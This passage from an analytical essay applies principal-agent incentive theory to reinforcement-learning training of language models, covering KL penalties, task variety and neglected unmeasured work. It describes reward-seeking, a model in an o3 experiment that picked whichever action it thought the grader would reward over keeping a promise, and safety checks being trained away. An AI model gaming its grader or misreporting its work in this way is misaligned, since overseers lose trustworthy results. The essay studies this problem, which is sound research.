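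Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from four organizations including OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out a formal framework for such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets ten updates, while a habit that helps on all of them can gain from all 1,000. Useful general skills, such as checking one's work, gain in the same way. Variety favors reward-seeking only to the extent that thinking about the grader helps the policy pass. Trainers want variety because it makes models more general.

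### Better measures or neglected work

The move to β = 0 may reflect a measure that has improved enough to justify a stronger incentive. In Holmström's models, the best bonus rate rises when the measure becomes less noisy or harder to fake. Reflection AI's separate test environments and adversarial agents make faking harder. Lambert takes this view, judging checkable rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

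The other reading treats passing the tests as the measured task and everything else as the neglected one. Tests rarely check whether code is easy to maintain, whether it has side effects elsewhere, or whether the model describes its work truthfully. If the score leaves out any of these entirely, Wang and Huang's theorem applies, and reducing noise in the tests does not help. Similarly, the best bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task formula was still 0.5 when the first task was measured perfectly.

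In their formula, the answer depends on whether the tasks compete. The evidence so far suggests that different kinds of work don't. While Beam trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, its software engineering scores held steady. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before it had trained on any search tasks. The formula gives a stronger bonus when tasks help each other, so the evidence supports the first reading on this point.

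In the o3 experiment, the model could not both complete the job and keep the promise, and the late checkpoint chose whichever it believed the grader would reward. Beam's training creates a milder conflict. Reflection AI penalizes the policy for response length, so an extra safety check that no test covers adds to the penalty without earning any reward.

A KL penalty would limit the effect of such a small reduction in reward. Suppose the policy starts out making the check half the time, and the check lowers the reward by 0.01. At β = 0.1, the policy would still make the check 47.5 percent of the time, however long it trained. Without a penalty, the idealized training matches β = 1/t after time t, so the rate would fall to 27 percent at t = 100 and to less than 0.01 percent at t = 1,000. With enough training, the size of the reduction stops mattering, as the size of the bonus does in the ten-hour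 example.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested splitting jobs of this kind, so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another, who can then be paid a flat salary, does the rest. Reflection AI's procedure is partly similar. It trained one expert model on checkable tasks and another for alignment, then trained a single model to imitate both. An employer can keep the two workers apart, but every response from the merged model has to strike some balance between the two experts' behavior.
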